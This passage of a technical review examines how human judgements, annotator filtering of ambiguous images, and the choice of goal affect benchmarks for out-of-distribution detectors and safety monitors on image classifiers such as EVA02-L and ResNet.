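Random variation doesn't explain the gap between networks and people. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, repeatedly resampled the model-vs-human data, and the gap remained, but they couldn't reliably tell most of the networks apart. Even with 400 images, the uncertainty interval for one comparison can span about 0.2. They therefore recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, while many conditions in model-vs-human have only 160.

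Some of the gap may come from how briefly people saw the images. Earlier researchers had used Imagen, an image generator, as a classifier and found that its error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest reported until then. They suggested that learning to generate images might be the reason. But Imagen also shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the images before giving them to an ordinary CLIP-style classifier, and its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.37 without retraining. They say this halves the remaining gap to people.

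The best amount of blur removes roughly the same detail that human vision filters out during a 200-millisecond glimpse. Without blur, the network could use fine detail that the participants barely saw. The blur may also have helped by bringing the network's accuracy closer to theirs. Wolff and colleagues note that a classifier needs roughly human accuracy to reach the highest error consistency.

Ollikka and colleagues' experiment with unusual poses showed that extra viewing time can remove most human errors. People who inspect an OOD test set can look for as long as they like, so the images that people miss at a glance may be a poor guide to the ones an inspector would find unclear.

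### Convolutional networks and transformers

Xu and colleagues' results support their abstract's claim that convolutional networks make more human-like mistakes than vision transformers in the near regime and less human-like ones in the far regime. Their introduction states the reverse.

Xu and colleagues ranked the networks using one condition per distortion in each regime. They averaged each network's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided by the same average between people. In the near regime, convolutional networks and vision-language models such as CLIP ranked significantly above vision transformers. In the far regime, transformers and vision-language models ranked about equally, and both ranked significantly above convolutional networks. Under heavy blur and noise, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero.

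Xu and colleagues attribute the change to the features each type of network uses. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, which mild distortions leave partly intact. Transformers rely less on texture, which may help them when a severe distortion removes fine detail.

Differences in accuracy offer another explanation. Klein and colleagues point out that error consistency can't be high when one observer is much more accurate than the other. Suppose people get 80% of mildly distorted images right and a transformer gets 95% right. Even if the transformer fails only on images that people also miss, the transformer and people agree on 85% of the images. The agreement expected by chance is 77%, so error consistency can't exceed (0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77), or 0.35. For a convolutional network with 80% accuracy, error consistency with people could reach 1.

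Low accuracy can similarly limit a weak network's score in the far regime. If people get 50% right and a convolutional network gets 10% right, their error consistency can't exceed 0.2. Dividing by the agreement between people doesn't correct for either limit. Misclassification agreement is less affected because it uses only images that both observers got wrong, and convolutional networks also scored very low on this measure in the far regime. But the published ranking combines the two measures, so some of the reversal may reflect accuracy rather than a change in which features matter.

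Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among their nine vision transformers, which further complicates the result. However, one misplaced network is unlikely to account for the whole reversal.

### Images that a network recognises and people don't

Ordinary distortions usually make recognition harder for both people and networks. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) instead altered correctly classified pictures so heavily that many became hard or impossible for people to recognise, while ensuring that one chosen network still labelled them correctly with almost complete confidence. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10.

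Borji mainly used stand-ins to measure human recognition, including a second network that had played no part in creating the images and a classifier trained on outlines. He also ran a pilot with five people, who chose one of the ten classes or "cannot tell" with no time limit. They made 260 judgements, including some on images with random noise. The table shows accuracy as the alteration gets larger, with the chosen network at 100% throughout.

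| Size of the alteration | People | Second network | Outline classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 93% | 60% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 96.5% | 40% |
| 5 | 63% | 80% | 19% |
| 8 | 37% | 64% | 13% |
| 16 | 8% | 48.5% | 10.5% |

The last figure for people rests on only 12 judgements, but at distortion size 12, with 23 judgements, accuracy was 9%. The drop is too large for the small sample to explain. The second network was a poor substitute for people here, since it still recognised almost half of the most heavily altered images. Random noise of the same size lowered human accuracy by a similar amount, and the pilot was too small to show whether the two effects differed.

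Borji then tested whether detectors would flag the altered images. He set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images, as in FPR@95. The table gives the share of altered images that each detector flagged.

| Detector | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152, ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
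| Energy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis score | 100% | 1% to 50%, rising with the size of the alteration | About 100% |

The result for MSP follows almost directly from how Borji made the images. He kept the network's confidence near 100%, so a detector that uses only this confidence has no sign that the images are unusual. Adversarial filtering ensured that MSP would fail on ImageNet-O in much the same way. Energy also depends only on the classifier's output.

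The Mahalanobis score's success is more informative, but the score isn't reliable. It flagged at most half of the images made for the transformer. When Borji designed the alterations with the detector in mind, it flagged none of the images made for the ResNet-18, and the network still labelled them correctly.

The ImageNet result is based on more limited evidence. It covers ten classes rather than 1,000, and CLIP was used in place of human judges. CLIP still identified 33% of the most heavily altered images. Images made to preserve one network's answer are also very unlike the photographs in an ordinary OOD test set, so these percentages don't measure how often monitors miss unfamiliar objects.

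The experiment shows that human difficulty and monitor difficulty can differ in both directions. With the ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis score flagged every image, even at sizes 1 and 2.5, where people recognised 88% of them. Those images show a known class and the network labels them correctly, so rejecting them is a false alarm. At sizes 12 and 16, people chose "cannot tell" about 80% of the time, but MSP accepted every image. An annotator who didn't know the original picture would have to call most of those images ambiguous.

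## Whether removing ambiguous images makes the test too easy for the monitor

Guérin and colleagues suspect that images people agree on may be too easy for the monitor, and they ask what should happen to images that are less clearly out-of-distribution (OOD). Both points apply to every test set that people have cleaned by hand, though the cleaning differs a good deal between sets.

| Test set | Who judged the images | What they dropped | What the design controls |
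|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | Graduate students, after a ResNet-50 had filtered the candidates | Images that looked unclear | The source, which is the full ImageNet |
| OpenImage-O | At least two labellers per image, from different groups | Images that either labeller called "difficult" or matched to one of ten suggested classes | The range of subjects, which follows what people photograph |
| NINCO | The researchers, image by image | Images with a visible or possible ImageNet object, and images without the intended OOD object | Hidden ImageNet objects |
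| ImageNet-OOD | The researchers, mostly class by class | All organisms, and classes that people can't reliably tell from known ones | The source, which is the full ImageNet |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Two annotators, and a third when they disagreed | 962 images with an ImageNet object and 980 ambiguous ones | The source and the original human check |

These rules exclude images for different reasons. For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues dropped a photograph if a known object might be in the background, even if they were certain about the main object. For Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues also dropped photographs whose main object nobody could name, which may include some that look like no known class. Yang and colleagues dropped whole classes from ImageNet-OOD, so they excluded even a photograph of a viola next to a violin, where the difference in size is clear.

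### How dropping images changes the error rate

For each candidate image that is truly OOD, whether or not anyone can tell, let Z be 1 if the monitor wrongly accepts it and 0 otherwise. Let K be 1 if the annotators keep the image and 0 if they drop it. The monitor's error rate on all these images is E[Z], the average of Z. The published error rate is E[Z | K=1], the average over the images the annotators kept.

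The published rate is the share of images that are both kept and wrongly accepted, divided by the share that are kept:

E[Z | K=1] = E[Z × K] / P(K=1)

The covariance of Z and K measures whether the two tend to be 1 together:

Cov(Z, K) = E[Z × K] − E[Z] × P(K=1)

Solving the second equation for E[Z × K] and putting the result into the first gives

E[Z | K=1] − E[Z] = Cov(Z, K) / P(K=1)

If the covariance is negative, the published rate is too low and the test is too easy. The same difference can be written in a form that is easier to read:

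E[Z | K=1] − E[Z] = P(K=0) × (E[Z | K=1] − E[Z | K=0])

Removing ambiguous images biases the measured error rate by the share of images removed, multiplied by the difference between the monitor's error rates on removed and kept images. The test becomes too easy only if the monitor fails more often on the removed images than on the kept ones. Difficulty for people matters only if the monitor also tends to fail more often on images that people find hard.

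Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts 60 of 600 clear OOD images (10%) and 125 of 250 unclear ones (50%). The annotators drop the unclear images, so the published error rate is 10%, but the rate on all 850 images is 185/850, or 21.8%. The formula gives the same gap, since the annotators drop 29.4% of the images and 0.294 × (10 − 50) is −11.8 points.

If the monitor also accepted 10% of the unclear images, dropping them would not change the acceptance rate. If it accepted only 4% of them, the overall rate would be 8.2%, and the cleaned test would be slightly too hard.

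Dropping images can also change which monitor looks better. For example, a second monitor might accept 15% of the clear images and 20% of the unclear ones. It would do worse than the first monitor on the cleaned set, where the first accepts only 10%, but better on all 850 images, where it would accept 16.5% and the first accepts 21.8%.

### What the ambiguous images in Fi-ImageNet-1k could change

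Nobody has published the monitors' error rates on the ambiguous images dropped from Fi-ImageNet-1k, but the number of those images limits how much dropping them could have changed the results. The best monitor with EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, accepted 65% of the 655 confirmed OOD images, or about 426. If all 980 ambiguous candidates were also OOD, the total would be 1,635 images, and the monitor's overall acceptance rate would be between 26% (426/1,635), if it rejected every ambiguous image, and 86% ((426 + 980)/1,635), if it accepted them all.

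This range is far wider than the sampling error, which is less than four points either way. It is also a worst case, because many of the ambiguous images probably show ImageNet objects. Among the candidates the annotators could classify, 40.5% were OOD. If the same share of the ambiguous images were OOD, there would be about 397 of them, and the overall rate would lie between 40% and 78%. It would reach 75% only if the monitor accepted 91% of those 397 images.

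Running the monitor on the 980 images would narrow the range of 26% to 86% without any new labels. Suppose it accepted 686 of them, or 70%. The overall rate would be highest if all the accepted images were OOD and all the rejected ones were in-distribution (ID), which gives (426 + 686)/(655 + 686), or 83%. It would be lowest in the opposite case, at 426/(655 + 294), or 45%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also left the ambiguous images out of the ID side of the test, which can make it easier too. Suppose all 980 ambiguous images were really ID and scored lower than every other ID image. To accept 95% of the ID set with them included, a threshold would have to accept 96.9% of the 48,365 images in the current set. That threshold would be lower, so it would accept more OOD images.

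Unclear images were much rarer in Bitterwolf and colleagues' audit of older test sets, but even a few can matter when the measured error rate is low. About 27 of the 400 images sampled from Places were unclear. With EVA02-L, the best detector accepts 14 of the 153 Places images confirmed as OOD, or 9.2%. If the 27 unclear images were also OOD, the rate could be anywhere from 8% to 23%, depending on how many of them the detector accepts.

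### Whether unclear images are harder for monitors

The direction of the bias depends on whether monitors accept unclear OOD images more often than clear ones. No published study appears to correlate annotators' disagreement with detector scores, image by image, on OOD candidates for ImageNet. The closest evidence comes from ID images.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared people's votes with the confidence of eight networks on two datasets. CIFAR-10H has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. FER+ consists of small photographs of faces, and up to ten people chose one of eight expressions for each. They measured human disagreement by the entropy of the votes:

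H = −[p(1) × ln p(1) + … + p(n) × ln p(n)] / ln n

Here n is the number of classes and p(i) is the share of people who chose class i. H is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the votes are spread evenly over all the classes. The rank correlation between H and a network's uncertainty ranged from 0.24 to 0.55. Singh and Pakrashi also cite an earlier comparison that included ImageNet. It used one trained network per dataset and found a weak correlation.

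They emphasise the images on which people disagreed but all eight networks chose the same class, which made up 50.4% of CIFAR-10H and 33.5% of FER+. The CIFAR-10H figure is partly due to the number of voters, since one stray vote out of about 50 breaks the agreement. If each person slipped at random on 1% of images, about 40% of clear images would fail to get a unanimous vote.

The same counts also show that the networks disagreed with one another more often on images that people disagreed about. On FER+, they disagreed on 54% of those images and 19% of the others. The published shares for CIFAR-10H imply rates of about 22% and 7%.

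The relationship was stronger in medical images. *Difficulty Translation in Histopathology Images* (2020) reports that a classifier was much less confident on polyp images when only two of three annotators agreed than when all three did.

If OOD images followed this pattern, dropping the unclear ones would make the test harder. A monitor that uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rejects images with low confidence, so it would do better on the unclear images than on the rest. A theory of how people build datasets points in the same direction. *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure* (2021) extends a model by Aitchison in which several annotators label each image and the dataset keeps only those on which they agree. Annotators who see an OOD image choose a class at random. The chance that S annotators all pick the same class is

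P(agreement) = p(1)^S + … + p(n)^S

If three annotators each choose at random among ten classes for an OOD image, the chance that they all agree is 10 × 0.1³, or 1%. If each annotator has a 90% chance of picking one class and a 10% chance of picking another, the chance that they all agree is 73%. In this theory, disagreement is itself a sign that an image is OOD, and a network that has learned how people's answers vary should be uncertain about the same images.

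The theory applies better to an image of a shapeless blur than to one of an elephant seal. People who mistake the seal for a sea lion agree on the same wrong class rather than answering at random, and the network may well predict that class too.

Results for ID images don't answer this question either. The network can be highly confident in the correct class of a clear ID image. Because a clear OOD image has no correct class, there is less reason to expect the network to be more confident on it than on an unclear OOD image.

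Whether MSP rejects an unclear image therefore depends largely on why it is unclear. Blur or bad lighting may lower the classifier's confidence, which leads MSP to reject the image. The classifier may still be confident when an image closely resembles a known class, and MSP will then accept it. The result varies even among lookalikes. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of ImageNet classes for which annotators often accepted both labels. Networks did no better than chance on some of these pairs but did well on others, probably because the original image searches had separated the classes in those pairs cleanly.

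The 980 ambiguous images in Fi-ImageNet-1k can include both lookalikes and poor pictures, but Rozumnyi and colleagues don't count the two separately. Guérin's suspicion is more plausible for the lookalikes than for the poor pictures, but removing all 980 images could make the test either easier or harder for the monitor.

### Whether an unsettled image can count as an error

A monitor that accepts an unclear image hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A half-hidden animal might be a sea lion or an elephant seal, and accepting the photograph is correct only if the animal belongs to an ID class. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that researchers can understand a detector's individual mistakes only if the test set contains no ID objects. Counting all the unclear images as OOD would bring back the ID contamination they worked to remove.

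This is a good reason to keep such images out of the main score, but it is stronger for some images than for others. Accepting a viola is an error even if nobody can tell it from a violin, and leaving the image out hides that error. Other images may have no single correct label. Yang and colleagues point out that an older benchmark includes "basin" as a new class, although many of its pictures look just like those in ImageNet's "lakeside" and could carry either label. There is no use in deciding which of those pictures a monitor should reject.

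Including images that can't be told apart from known ones also makes a test less informative. If a monitor can't distinguish photographs of violas from photographs of violins, a threshold that accepts 95% of the violins also accepts 95% of the violas. If a test set contains 250 such violas and 600 clear OOD images, a monitor that rejects all 600 still has an error rate of 28%. Every monitor that depends on the photograph alone has the same difficulty, so the extra images do little to show which monitor is better. They do give some indication of how a monitor would perform in use, where it would also encounter violas that no one can recognise.

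A user could also decide that a monitor should reject any image that people can't label with confidence. Singh and Pakrashi take this view of images that divide annotators, arguing that people would ask for an expert's opinion. Rejection is then correct for every unclear image, whatever its true label. But this rule penalises a system that is more accurate than its annotators, as a network may be on pictures of limpkins.

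### More evidence, or separate results

Annotators can settle some unclear images when they have more information, as they did when Tsipras and colleagues showed them the possible labels side by side. In the second inspection for Fi-ImageNet-1k, extra evidence settled 57% of the photographs that earlier annotators had marked "uncertain".

Outside evidence can make a test harder for the monitor, because annotators can keep images they couldn't label by eye. For example, a reverse image search may lead to a web page that names the animal in a photograph that would leave an expert unsure. The monitor has only the pixels. Such an image belongs in a test of how often the monitor fails in practice, but it is less useful for finding out whether a better monitor is possible, because the photograph may not contain the information any monitor would need.

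Researchers can also keep the unclear images and report results on them separately. *Difficulty Translation in Histopathology Images* does this for its polyp classifier in a table of AUROC by level of agreement.

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| High annotator agreement | 91.3% |
| Low annotator agreement | 66.0% |
| All images | 83.1% |

If *Difficulty Translation in Histopathology Images* had kept only the images with high agreement, the classifier would have scored eight points higher than it does on the whole set. The 66.0% probably understates its performance, though, because a label that one of three annotators disputed is more likely to be wrong, and a classifier loses points for disagreeing with a wrong label. These results also come from a classifier tested on known classes, so they illustrate how to report the effect, not how large it would be for a monitor.

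The inspection of Fi-ImageNet-1k produced three groups of images that would suit such a table: those on which two annotators agreed at once, those on which they agreed only after a third joined, and those never settled. For the first two groups, Rozumnyi and colleagues could report the share of OOD images that each monitor wrongly accepts. For the unsettled images, they could report the share it accepts without calling any of these an error. If monitors accepted far more of the disputed OOD images than of the undisputed ones, that would support the suspicion that requiring agreement selects easy images.

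Levels of agreement are hard to compare across test sets, however. Two labellers who see ten suggested classes may agree because neither thought of the right one, while two experts with a reference book may disagree over a detail the labellers would miss. A table of this kind needs to include what the annotators saw and how many of them judged each image.

### What the monitor is for

All these calculations assume that a monitor should reject new classes and accept known ones. That makes sense for someone who wants to find new kinds of object, and Yang and colleagues mention collecting data and teaching a network new classes over time. But someone who relies on the classifier's answers may care more about whether each answer is right.

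Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should have this second goal. They define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs for which its answer matches the truth Ω:

D(f) = all x for which f(x) = Ω(x)

A perfect monitor accepts everything in this set and rejects everything else. The two goals differ on known objects that the classifier gets wrong.

| Image | Classifier's answer | If the goal is to find new classes | If the goal is to catch errors |
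|---|---|---|---|
| Known class | Right | Accept | Accept |
| Known class | Wrong | Accept | Reject |
| New class | Always wrong | Reject | Reject |

Guérin and colleagues used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector on small-image datasets such as CIFAR-10. They paired each of two networks with 27 OOD sets, nine of which contained new classes. In most of the 18 experiments with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on images from known classes.

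That percentage depends on how many OOD images a test contains. ImageNet's validation set has a more natural mix, because nobody chose how many OOD images to include. EVA02-L gives a correct class for 91.5% of the ID images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, which leaves about 4,100 errors, compared with 655 confirmed OOD images. A monitor that rejected exactly those 655 images would catch only about 14% of the network's wrong answers.

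The choice of goal also affects how monitors rank. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors and found that their ranking at detecting OOD images poorly predicted their ranking at catching errors. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) had already scored the two tasks separately in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They counted an alarm on a misclassified ID image as a mistake in OOD detection but as correct for avoiding a failure. They tested three monitors on 79 test sets, which included new classes, noise, altered images and deliberate attacks. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one.

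On ImageNet, changing the monitor's goal, and so which images count as in-distribution (ID), can reverse the ranking of two detection methods. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared MSP with GradNorm, which computes its score from the gradients of the network's training loss. The comparison used a ResNet-50 and averaged FPR@95 over four OOD sets. MSP was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm when all validation images counted as ID, but 16.6 points better when only the images the network classified correctly did.

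The OOD images were the same in both comparisons, so the reversal must come from the threshold. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 ID images right, and MSP gives its lowest scores to the 200 wrong answers. To accept 95% of the ID images, or 950, the threshold must be low enough to let in 150 wrong answers, and MSP might then also accept 60% of the OOD images. If only the 800 right answers count as ID, 95% is 760 images. The threshold can then be higher than the scores of all the wrong answers, and MSP might accept only 30% of the OOD images. Another detector, whose scores don't depend on whether the answer is right, would keep about the same threshold and might accept 45% of the OOD images both times.

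Yang and colleagues found the same mechanism behind many published gains. They conclude that newer detectors did better on earlier test sets because they gave higher scores to misclassified ID images, not because they detected more OOD images. A monitor meant to catch errors should give misclassified images lower scores.

Zhu and colleagues also proposed a measure that covers both kinds of failure:

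detection error rate = (right answers rejected + wrong answers accepted) / all answers

They computed it for 45 classifiers on eight test sets, four with new classes and four with ordinary or altered images of known ones. No detector consistently beat MSP by a significant margin. With the VGG19 network and a threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified training images, MSP had an average error rate of 31.8%, against 33.7% for ReAct and 68.3% for ViM. With a 95% threshold, ReAct's error rate was slightly lower than MSP's (21.2% against 21.8%), which shows that small differences in this measure depend on the threshold.

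Judging a monitor by whether it catches a network's errors still requires clean labels. Zhu and colleagues counted every answer on their four new-class sets as wrong, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found many objects from ImageNet classes in two of those sets, Places and Textures. If a network correctly labels a hayfield "hay" and the monitor accepts the answer, this scoring counts it as a mistake by the monitor.

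Work from 2026 still pursues both goals. Rozumnyi and colleagues use the new-class definition, so the monitor should accept every ID image, including those the classifier gets wrong. Singh and Pakrashi ask whether confidence is a safe basis for decisions, and advise against trusting it by default.

Testing a monitor for errors takes less information about an unclear image than testing a monitor for new classes. For example, if the classifier answers "otter" for the animal that could be a sea lion or an elephant seal, the answer is wrong either way, and the monitor should reject it. Researchers could score such cases if annotators recorded the plausible names for each unclear image instead of only marking it "ambiguous". They still couldn't score the answer "sea lion", because it might be right. MSP accepts such an answer when the classifier is confident, so the unscored images would include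 many of those where MSP is most likely to accept an error.
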